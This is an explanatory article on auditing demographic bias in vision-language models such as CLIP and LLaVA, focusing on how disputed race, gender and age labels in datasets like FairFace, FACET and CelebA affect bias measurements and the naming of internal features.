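# Auditing demographic bias inside vision-language models when the demographic labels are disputed

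## What is a demographic audit of a vision-language model, and where do labels enter it?

A vision-language model processes images and text together. People use these models to search photo collections, describe pictures and sort images into categories, and many of the pictures show people. A demographic audit tests whether the model treats those people differently according to gender, race, age or a similar attribute. Most audits compare the model's answers, rankings or mistakes across groups. Some also examine the numbers the model computes before producing an output, to find which of them carry demographic information. Either way, someone has to label which of the pictured people count as women, as Black or as old. These labels usually come from an annotator looking at a photograph, and they are open to dispute.

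### Two kinds of model

The best-known model of the first kind is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and both kinds of vector lie in one shared space. How well an image $u$ and a text $v$ match is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

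$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each step of CLIP's training takes a batch of $N$ true image-text pairs, raises their similarity, and lowers the similarity of the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs. A user can then classify a photograph without further training by writing a short text for each category ("a photo of a doctor", "a photo of a nurse") and choosing the text closest to the image. To search for images, the user compares one text with many images.

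Models of the second kind answer questions about an image in words. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how LLaVA, an open model, does this. A CLIP image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, another layer converts them into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes its answer from these and the user's question. Demographic information in CLIP's image encoder can therefore reach LLaVA's answers. But auditors need different tests for the two models, because CLIP outputs a similarity score and LLaVA outputs sentences.

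### Output-only tests

An output-only test compares a model's behaviour across groups without looking inside the model. The simplest version compares error rates. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had a CLIP model sort photographs into 42 occupations. The photographs came from FACET, a benchmark with labels for each person's occupation, gender and age. The model correctly classified 37.2% of the 180 doctors labelled male and 13.4% of the 179 labelled female, a gap of 23.8 percentage points. It classified 78.2% of the doctors labelled female as nurses, compared with 39.4% of those labelled male. A common fairness criterion, equality of opportunity, requires the rate of correct positive decisions to be the same in every group, as Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language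 Models*. The test here uses the occupation label to determine whether the model made an error and the gender label to determine which group's error rate includes it.

For image search the usual measure is Max Skew. It comes from *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), a paper about LinkedIn's search for job candidates, and Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, applied it to CLIP. The auditor enters a query that ought to have nothing to do with demographics, such as "a photo of a good person", and takes the $k$ images that the model ranks highest. For each group $a$, the auditor divides the group's share of those images, $f_a$, by the share it should have, $d_a$, takes the logarithm, and keeps the largest result:

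$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_a\,\ln\frac{f_a}{d_a}$$

If a search returns ten images, seven labelled male and three labelled female, and the desired share is half each, the skew is ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, for men and ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, for women. Max Skew is the larger value, 0.34, where 0 would mean a perfect match with the desired shares. If a second annotator judges that one of the seven men is a woman, Max Skew drops to ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, so the measured bias falls by nearly half although the model is the same. One changed label hardly matters in real audits, which use longer lists (Berg and colleagues took the top 1,000), but a consistent tendency across all the labels still would.

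Berg and colleagues found gender scores between 0.185 and 0.233 for four versions of the original CLIP, averaged over many queries. Measured against an even split, a score of 0.233 on a single query means that one gender fills about 63% of the results. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) recounts a similar earlier result, in which men appeared in about 64% of the images that CLIP returned for gender-neutral searches, on average.

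The auditor also has to choose the desired share. *SANER* (2024), a paper on reducing bias in CLIP, gives every group an equal share, while *From Global to Local* (2025), on how CLIP's biases carry over to other tasks, uses each group's share of the whole image collection. If 60% of a collection shows men, the search with seven men in ten scores 0.34 against an equal share and 0.15 against the collection's share. Choosing the queries also involves a value judgment. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their method presupposes a normative view of which queries should be independent of demographics, and they give "19th century dockworker" as one that may fairly return mostly men. An auditor with perfect labels would still have to justify both choices.

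Audits that use finer groups depend more on the labels. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, put 374 words into short captions, retrieved the 100 closest faces for each from the FairFace dataset, and counted the race and gender labels among them. For "homemaker", more than half of the faces one CLIP model returned were labeled "Indian" and "female". That finding depends on how clearly "Indian" can be distinguished from the six other racial categories in FairFace.

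If a model answers questions, an auditor can also check how often it refuses. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) audited six such models and found that refusal rates for demographic queries ranged from 0 to 65% depending on the group.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

None of these tests shows which part of a model is responsible for a bias. An auditor has to examine the model's activations to find out. These are the numbers that each layer computes from its input and passes to the next. An internal feature is a part of the model, or a direction in its activations, that responds to some kind of input. It may be a single neuron, an attention head (a component that gathers information from different patches of the image), or a particular combination of many neurons.

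A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding demographic information there. The auditor records the activations $h$ that a set of labelled images produces, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{female}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

comes as near as possible to the labels, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the fitted formula also predicts the labels of new images, the activations contain something that tracks the labels. The vector $w$ is then a concept direction, a line through activation space that stands for "female" as the labels define it. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, fitted such a probe to 200 examples with clearly visible gender and reached 97% accuracy at the fourth layer and 94.5% at the sixteenth. High accuracy of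 this kind means agreement with the labels. If annotators went by hair and clothing, a probe that responds to hair and clothing will do very well.

A probe can only find what the auditor already has labels for. Reading neurons one at a time has a different drawback, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives the example of a neuron that fires both for cellphones and for rulers. A common explanation is that models store concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to pull the combinations apart. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a longer list of units $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations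 for the encoder and the decoder:

$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

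The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the units, so $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Another design, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ most active units. Zaigrajew and colleagues used TopK to expand CLIP's 768 numbers per image into 6,144 units. With 64 units active at a time, the reconstruction missed 17.2% of the variance in the activations, and with 256 active it missed 1.1%. A short list of active units is easier for an auditor to read, but the variance it misses may hold some of the demographic information the auditor is looking for.

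### An internal audit in four steps

An internal audit finds features, names them, tests whether they affect the output, and measures the disparity between groups. The need for demographic labels differs from step to step.

Features can be found without demographic labels. The loss above uses an activation and its reconstruction, but no information about gender or race. Yasser and colleagues needed even less work, because their candidates were the 384 attention heads already built into CLIP's image encoder. The choice of training images still affects what a sparse autoencoder learns, as An, Jang and colleagues (2026) saw in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, which presents a method called DeBiasLens. When they trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, one of the "female" units also responded to a hairstyle. Training on FairFace gave units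 that followed the demographic labels more closely, but FairFace is balanced by race and gender, which required labelling its images first.

Labels usually become unavoidable when the auditor names a unit. After training, a unit has only a number. To call unit 3,552 "female", the auditor either compares its activity across labelled images or matches it against words. An and colleagues used labelled images, and they state that their method needs labels for this step but not for training. Yasser and colleagues matched units against phrases such as "feminine face" and "elder", which requires no labelled photographs, but the auditor then has to defend the choice of phrases.

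In the third step, called ablation, the auditor alters the feature and observes the output. Yasser and colleagues replaced the output of four heads with each head's average over all images, so those heads no longer distinguished one image from another. An and colleagues set the chosen units to zero, ran the decoder, and blended the result $\hat{v}$ with the original activation $v$ as $\alpha\hat{v}+(1-\alpha)v$. The auditor can perform either operation and see that the output has changed without demographic labels, but needs them again to determine whether the change narrowed a gap between groups.

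Labels can also re-enter an audit earlier than the auditor intended. Yasser and colleagues used words to rank the heads, but they set the selection cut-offs by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one with the lowest bias score, computed from FACET's gender labels. They acknowledge the risk of circularity, and their main defence is a control in which they ablated random heads from the same layers. The bias score, Cramér's V, is 0 when the model's predictions are distributed alike for both genders and rises towards 1 as they diverge. It fell from 0.381 to 0.362 when they ablated the chosen heads and stayed at 0.381 when they ablated random ones. Searching that many combinations makes any result look better than it is, but the drop is about nine times the standard deviation of the random runs, so the search alone probably doesn't explain it.

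The same sort of control makes the DeBiasLens results look more mixed than the headline result suggests. In CLIP's image encoder, with the activations fully replaced ($\alpha=1$), zeroing the "age" units lowered Max Skew for age to 72.7 (on a scale multiplied by 100), compared with 90.1 for zeroing random units. Max Skew for gender was 10.5 after zeroing the "gender" units and 10.6 after zeroing random units, so the "gender" units can hardly be what reduced gender bias in that test. The more likely cause is passing the activations through the autoencoder, which at full replacement also lowered accuracy on an ordinary object-recognition test from 99.5% to 59.1%.

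The last step repeats the output-only tests with the feature removed, which normally requires demographic labels. After Yasser and colleagues ablated their four heads, the model correctly classified 29.6% of female doctors and 38.3% of male doctors, shrinking the gap from 23.8 points to 8.7. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because those heads had been pushing the model to label people of both professions as nurses. Some groups have too few labeled images to score. FACET's label for non-binary people covers only 55 of the 25,416 images in this audit, with fewer than 20 in any occupation. Yasser and colleagues therefore included phrases for non-binary people when ranking the heads but had no usable test of how ablation affected that group.

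### The dispute over names

One side in the dispute holds that a feature's name is only as reliable as the labels behind it. Lee and colleagues write that annotators' bias is impossible to avoid in computer vision unless the pictured people label themselves, and that race is a social construct with no definition everyone would accept. Applied to internal features, the objection is that a "female" unit is a unit that responds to pictures annotators called female. It might respond to long hair or make-up, as the CelebA unit partly did. The objection is stronger when the same labels are used to name units and to score bias. An and colleagues used FairFace's labels both to pick their image units and to compute Max Skew. If those labels depend on some visual cue, that cue affects both steps, and the audit will look consistent.

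Others argue that internal evidence is useful even when the labels are imperfect, because outputs can mislead. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four question-answering models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When forced to guess, the models called babysitters male in 72 to 97% of cases, though their internal activity for babysitters often leaned female. The researchers call this kind of divergence "a concrete blind spot for output-level auditing". They measured the lean using lists of words such as "father" and "wife" instead of labelled photographs, but a human annotator still checked every picture and removed those with visible signs of gender.

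Internal tests also have a practical use, because output tests show that a bias exists but not which components to repair. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* and want auditors to use both kinds of test. But their own experiment gives limited support for using internal tests to guide repairs. Across six layers of one LLaVA model, a layer's sensitivity to interference correlated only weakly (r = 0.33) with how much bias an intervention there removed.

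The dispute over demographic labels affects some findings more than others. One of the four heads that Yasser and colleagues ablated, in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, accounted for most of the change in how the model classified doctors. Without that head, the model labels fewer doctors as nurses. An auditor can check this result with occupation labels alone. To show that the head encodes gender, the auditor also has to label which of those doctors are women, and those labels are disputed.

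## How were the race, gender and age labels made, and how consistent are they?

Many of the labels in the audits described so far come from three public image collections: FairFace, FACET and CelebA. FairFace (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2021) contains 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For FACET (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), annotators described about 50,000 people in 32,000 images. CelebA (2015) contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found CelebA in 16 of them, more than any other image collection.

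A fourth collection, MIAP, covers the people in 100,000 pictures from Google's Open Images. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (*A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, 2021) made it because the original labels omitted people in about 30% of those pictures, especially pictures that showed women.

| Dataset | Annotators | Categories | If annotators disagreed | Individual votes |
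|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Three online crowd workers per face | Seven races, two genders, age groups | Majority of three, then a second trio, then removal | The paper mentions only the final label |
| CelebA | A labelling company | Male or not, young or not; no race | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| FACET | Trained annotators in six countries | Three kinds of gender presentation, three age groups, ten skin tones; no race | Three annotators for skin tone only, with their answers added up | Counts for each skin tone |
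| MIAP | Annotators with written guidelines and example pictures | Feminine, masculine or unknown; young, middle, older or unknown; no race | The paper describes no repeated labelling | None described |

### What a vote of three throws away

FairFace's race categories are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's list and split off groups that, in their view, "look clearly distinct". They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. They treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, although many others treat it as an ethnicity.

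Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, gender and age of each face. If at least two of them agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the face to three more workers, and removed it if those workers did not agree either.

Under this rule a face that split the workers two to one gets the same label as a face on which all three agreed. Suppose that 60% of workers would call a certain man Latino and 40% would call him White. At least two of three randomly chosen workers will choose Latino with probability

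$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$$

So a different trio of annotators would have labeled him White about a third of the time. The dataset would not record any uncertainty about the label in either case.

The removal step does little about this. With two genders, three votes always produce a majority, so no face is removed for disputed gender. Race has more options, but most disputed faces are still kept. If workers split evenly between three races, all three votes differ only 22% of the time. This happens with two groups of three workers in a row only 5% of the time, so the face would still receive a single race label in 95% of cases.

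Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the voted labels, ran it over the whole dataset, and checked by hand the faces where its answer differed from the label. This works well for catching one worker's mistake but poorly for catching a labeling habit that many workers share, because a model trained on their labels will probably have learned the habit too. Kärkkäinen and Joo themselves name the annotators' subjectivity as a potential drawback. Some users of the dataset choose wording that reflects this subjectivity. For example, Bell and Sagun (2022) refer to FairFace's "race-annotation groups" in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*.

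Labeling by a vote of three annotators is still common. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a newer face collection, uses the majority vote of at least three annotators per image, and a team of five reviews random samples. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), a paper on auditing face datasets, three non-experts sorted people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The three rarely all agreed on how to tell type III from type IV, so the researchers merged the two types. This removed the disagreement from the labels, but also removed a distinction that an auditor might have wanted.

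### Labels for appearance, and the option not to answer

Annotators for FACET and MIAP had a narrower task than FairFace's annotators. They described how a person presents, and both teams state that a photograph cannot reveal someone's gender. FACET's options are "more stereotypically female", "more stereotypically male" and outside the gender binary. MIAP's guidelines stated that no single feature defines gender expression, and the example pictures included women with short hair. MIAP's annotators had to pick the older age category whenever they were unsure. FACET's age groups are under 25, 25 to 65, and over 65. FACET's annotators worked in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, and first had to pass a test against reference answers. FACET has no race labels, partly because its team does not consider race visually salient.

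Annotators could also mark a label as unknown. In FACET they did so for the gender presentation of 11% of people and the age of 21%. In MIAP they did so, for each attribute, for about 40% of the 454,331 outlined people, many of whom were in crowded scenes or had no visible face. Schumann and colleagues later changed gender to unknown for everyone labelled young as well. An audit that leaves out the unknowns tests the model on the people who were easiest for annotators to classify, and they may be easier for the model too.

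Gustafson and colleagues collected several opinions per person only for skin tone. The gap between male and female doctors that Yasser and colleagues measured on FACET therefore depends on one annotator's view of each doctor's gender. Although the annotators had careful instructions, nobody can work out from FACET how often a second annotator would have disagreed.

Some researchers now use software to assign the labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes automatic labels for perceived gender and race, which the researchers tuned to agree closely with what they call perceived stereotypes. They used only two genders because visual cues are generally inadequate for recognising a non-binary person, and because InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model they cite as an automatic labeller, rarely output "nonbinary". A single automatic labeller gives no votes to compare, so disagreement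 doesn't show up.

### Agreement beyond chance

Where two people have labelled the same pictures, the obvious measure is how often they agree. It misleads when one category is much more common than the rest. Suppose two annotators each call 90 faces out of 100 "young" and 10 "old", without looking at the pictures. They will still agree on about 82 faces, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

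$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agree on 89 faces out of 100 and would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, kappa is (0.89 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.39. They agreed on only 7 more faces than expected by chance, out of a possible 18.

In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), two coders described the people in clips from OpenAI's Sora 2. They agreed on age for 89% of the figures, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38 because 88% of the figures looked 20 to 30 years old. They agreed on race only 68% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.53. They always agreed on gender. The researchers dropped race from their analysis because the coders had not agreed well enough.

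In CelebA, too, gender labels are more consistent than age labels. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of its images with its 40 true-or-false attributes. The two disagreed about "Male" on 23 images, "Young" on 169, "Attractive" on 377 and "High Cheekbones" on 512, the last being about the rate expected from random guessing. The paper doesn't report kappas for these counts, but they can be roughly estimated. If the two annotators used each label about as often as CelebA does (74% of faces young and 44% male, in another sample from the same study), kappa is about 0.95 for "Male" and 0.56 for "Young". Annotators seldom disagree about the gender of a celebrity in a clear photograph, but they often disagree about who is young, and CelebA has no category between young and not young.

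### Consistent labels can still be wrong

Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and compared the published labels within each pair. "Male" differed in 12 pairs and "Young" in 190 (under 4%), compared with 17% for the two independent annotators. CelebA's creators wrote only that "a professional labeling company" did the work, so outsiders can't tell why the published labels differed so rarely. Perhaps the same worker often labelled both copies, or the company labelled one celebrity at a time.

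Consistent labels can still be inaccurate. The "Bald" label differed in only 25 of the duplicate pairs, but Wu and colleagues had two people check 500 faces tagged as bald and settle their differences by discussion, and the pair judged 217 of the tags wrong. They also rejected 196 of 500 tags for having a beard. The gender tags were much more accurate, and most of the errors were among the "male" tags, where 21 of 500 were wrong, compared with 1 of 563 "not male" tags. Wu and colleagues don't know the causes, but they suggest that stubble is hard to classify and that the company may have defined baldness differently than they did.

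Errors in beard labels matter for a gender audit even if the gender labels are good. An auditor checking whether a "male" feature really responds to facial hair needs reliable labels for both gender and facial hair, and CelebA has them only for gender. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) also reported that CelebA labels were inconsistent between photographs of the same person, and *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) showed contradictory tags for hats, beards and glasses.

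### Race labels across datasets

Race labels vary between datasets as well as between annotators. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether the same race label covers the same faces in different datasets. They reduced the labels in four face datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) to four shared categories: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They then trained one image classifier on each dataset, as a stand-in for its annotators, and had every classifier label the faces in all four datasets.

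Each classifier matched the labels for between 81 and 93% of unseen faces from its own dataset, but its average across the other three datasets was only between 72 and 81%. The classifier trained on BFW had the lowest result, matching FairFace's labels for 64% of faces. The classifier trained on FairFace had a comparatively small drop, from 86% on its own dataset to an average of 81% on the others.

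A classifier can fail on a new dataset because the labelling rules differ or because it has never seen similar faces. BFW, for example, contains only 800 people. To separate the two explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds, trained a classifier on each third, and measured how well the three agreed on faces from the other datasets, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. On average, these trios agreed slightly more than the four classifiers trained on full datasets, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.67 on BFW's faces and 0.60 against 0.55 on FairFace's, although each member had far fewer training images. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules about race. Their evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the thirds of one dataset share the same kind of photographs as well as the same annotators, and the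 LAOFIW trio agreed less than the four full classifiers.

The four full classifiers agreed most about people labelled Black, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The lowest value for any category in any dataset was 0.44, for White faces in FairFace. The disagreements also clustered on particular people. In BFW and RFW, which contain several photographs of each person, some people received the same race label in nearly every photograph, while others repeatedly received conflicting labels. Adding more photographs of the same people would therefore not average out these disagreements.

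Khan and Fu then gathered 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans, 0.94 for Icelanders, 0.89 for Gambians, 0.70 for Bengalis, 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch of western South Asia. With samples this small, the difference between Sardinians and Filipinos isn't meaningful, but the difference between Koreans and Baloch is unlikely to be chance. Khan and Fu interpret this to mean that the datasets contain stereotypes, and that people who look unlike the stereotype of their region get unstable labels. They suspect that agreement about Black faces is high because the collections include a narrow range of Black people, which is consistent with the Ethiopian result.

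*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found a similar division when 19 people judged the race of 300 AI-generated faces, 50 for each of six intended categories. They could reliably identify the Asian, Black and White faces but not the Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian ones, which the researchers then merged into "Others". The raters may have struggled because the image generator drew those three groups badly. But FairFace has a separate category for each of the three, and Hamidieh and colleagues' finding about "homemaker" concerns faces labelled Indian.

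Annotators can also agree more readily on generated faces than on photographs. For *SynPAIN* (2025), a synthetic collection of faces with and without expressions of pain, two annotators reached a kappa of 1.00 for gender and for age and 0.92 for race. These faces were generated to fit demographic categories. Flickr users do not choose their photographs to fit such categories, so an auditor should not expect the same agreement on FairFace, which uses Flickr photographs.

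### Skin tone

Some auditors label skin tone instead of race. Kärkkäinen and Joo argued against relying on skin tone, because lighting changes how skin looks and because tone cannot separate groups such as East Asian and White. However, the best evidence on the effect of adding annotators comes from skin tone labels. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested the ten-tone Monk scale. They photographed 19 people in good and bad light, and Ellis Monk, the sociologist who created the scale, decided the reference answers.

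Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated these people first. The researchers had considered using dermatologists, but in a pilot the dermatologists tried to judge the skin underneath the clothes. The median answer was within one tone of Monk's for 89% of images in India and 83% in the United States. The two groups differed significantly on three images. For one person, the photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose the darker tones 5 to 7.

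The main experiment used trained crowd workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, five per country, so each image had 25 ratings. Schumann and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the pictured people rather than between raters. Within each country, it was 0.90 to 0.96 for the well-lit reference images and 0.82 to 0.95 for the badly lit ones. It stayed high, at 0.875 to 0.91, on 86,809 faces from Open Images. With all five countries combined, the median rating was within one tone of Monk's answer for 18 of the 19 people.

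How much do more raters help? If a single rater's reliability is $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The lowest value in the study was 0.82. Averaging three raters would raise it to 0.93, and averaging ten would raise it to 0.98. The formula assumes that raters err independently, but their errors were not fully independent, because ratings differed systematically between countries. Ten raters from one country would give a steadier average, but it would still reflect that country's habits. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten ratings for difficult images, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. For well-lit images, they think one rater per region is enough.

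Skin-tone labels can have a high intraclass correlation even when annotators often disagree about the exact tone. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), one expert labelled 3,564 people on the Monk scale, following a ten-page protocol that forbade inferences from race, and other annotators checked a subset. They chose exactly the same tone for 38.8% of that subset and came within one tone for 88%. The intraclass correlation was still 0.939, because one tone is a small difference on a ten-tone scale. This high correlation is reassuring if the auditor treats skin tone as a number, but if the auditor divides people into "lighter" and "darker" groups, many of those near the boundary will change groups when the annotator changes.

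FACET captures uncertainty about skin tone better than a single label would. Three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring tones per person, and the dataset reports how often they chose each tone, so an auditor can see whether the choices are close together or spread out. The annotators still marked skin tone as unknown for 37% of people, far more than for gender or age.

### When the pictured people answer for themselves

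An auditor can avoid annotators' guesses by using a dataset whose subjects described themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents one such dataset, Sony's FHIBE, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and areas. Participants consented, received payment, submitted photographs of themselves, and reported their age, ancestry and pronouns. The researchers asked for pronouns instead of gender. According to the paper's supplement, participants had to name at least one broad region of ancestry, such as Africa or Asia, and could name several, whereas FairFace workers had to choose one race for each face.

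Self-reported labels are also uncertain. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) state in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony accepted ages and pronouns as reported because it could not check them. Participants reported both their natural skin tone and their apparent skin tone in each picture. Quality checkers could add their own answer if they thought the apparent tone was wrong, so some labels include outside judgement. FHIBE identifies each annotator by an anonymous number and includes any age, pronouns and ancestry the annotator disclosed, so researchers can test whether an annotation depends on who made it.

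The terms of use also affect which datasets an internal audit can use. Gustafson and colleagues forbid any training on FACET's annotations, which on a strict reading rules out fitting a linear probe to them. Sony also forbids training on FHIBE, but makes an exception for methods that detect or reduce bias. FHIBE's drawback is its small size. When Xiang and colleagues grouped its images by the combination of pronoun, age group, detailed ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, too few to estimate most error rates.

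Researchers also cannot use FHIBE alone to measure how often annotators guess correctly, because Sony's annotators outlined bodies and marked head positions but did not guess anyone's pronouns, age or ancestry. Researchers would have to show the photographs to new annotators and compare their guesses with the self-reported labels.

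## What are these labels supposed to measure, and do they?

Suppose researchers made that comparison and found a man whom annotators had labelled White but who calls himself Latino. The annotators may still have recorded accurately how he looks to strangers. Whether the label is an error depends on what the dataset's creators meant it to measure, and they often don't say.

### Constructs and assumptions

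Social scientists have long studied things they cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought their vocabulary to research on algorithmic fairness. Something that researchers want to measure but cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status, is called a construct. Researchers measure something observable instead, such as income, and assume that it relates to the construct in a particular way. That assumption can fail. For example, a rich artist who earns little has a higher socioeconomic status than income alone suggests.

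Jacobs and Wallach argue that many unfair systems come from treating a measurement as if it were the construct it is assumed to capture. One of their examples is software that US healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers measured a patient's need by the cost of treatment. Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment had cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black.

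Even measuring height involves assumptions. If a person's true height is $h$, the $n$th measurement is

$$\hat{h}_n=h+\epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches $h$. But they don't always average out. On dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. Annotators' shared habits have the same effect: if each annotator makes the same error $b$ in addition to a random one, the average approaches $h+b$. Race is not a number like height, but the same reasoning applies to the share of annotators who choose a category.

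Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree, from validity, which is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. They leave agreement between raters out of their account of reliability because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. It is highly relevant to labels made from photographs, because the annotators are the measuring instrument. But high agreement, such as annotators reach on the gender of celebrities, is evidence that the labels are reliable, not that they are valid.

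### Seven kinds of validity, applied to a race label

Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it. Face validity, the easiest to obtain, means that the measurements look plausible. Race labels made from photographs usually look plausible, but this is weak evidence because the person checking them judges faces by much the same habits as the annotators.

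Content validity means that the measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else. Race has several competing meanings, so a dataset's creators have to state whether they mean identity, ancestry or appearance. If they mean identity or ancestry, a photograph omits most of the relevant evidence and includes irrelevant details such as lighting. The format of a label can also leave out part of the construct. The US Census has let people mark several races since 2000 (Benthall and Haynes, 2018, *Racial categories in machine learning*), but a FairFace label cannot record that someone is both Black and White.

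Convergent validity means agreement with other measurements of the same construct. Khan and Fu tested something close to this and found that classifiers trained on different datasets often disagreed about race. Jacobs and Wallach warn against checking one unvalidated measurement against another, so even agreement would have proved little. A comparison with people's descriptions of themselves is more informative. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) describes one for gender, in which researchers ran face-analysis software on Twitter users' profile pictures. Of the 2,433 users whose profiles contained words such as "mom" or "wife", the software labelled 82% as female. Of the 2,033 whose profiles contained words such as "dad" or "husband", it labelled 86% as male. Some mismatches may come from profile pictures that show somebody else.

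A measurement lacks discriminant validity if it also picks up other constructs. Race labels, for example, may pick up social class. Benthall and Haynes cite research in which people's racial identification and how others classified them changed after they went to prison or received welfare. Other researchers attribute those changes to measurement error. If the effect is real, clothes and surroundings in a photograph could influence an annotator in the same way. An auditor who used the labels to find a "race" feature might then find one that partly tracks poverty.

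A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts related things that were not used to make it. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) cites a US study that compared five ways of measuring race. Each gave a different picture of inequality, and a self-reported measure with five categories explained more of the variation in income, housing and health. This is evidence that a stranger's perception is not always the better guide to how society treats someone.

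Hypothesis validity is similar, but concerns whether the measurement supports established findings about the construct. According to Benthall and Haynes, many studies show that US schools and courts treat lighter-skinned Black people more favourably than darker-skinned ones. An auditor who has only the label "Black" could not detect such a difference in a model.

The last kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Keyes cites evidence that misgendering people, or referring to them by the wrong gender, harms their self-esteem and leads them to expect rejection. An audit could contribute to this harm even if its labels stay in a research file, because a linear probe for "female" is itself a gender classifier, and anyone who obtains it can run it on the same model's activations for new photographs.

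### The case against the categories

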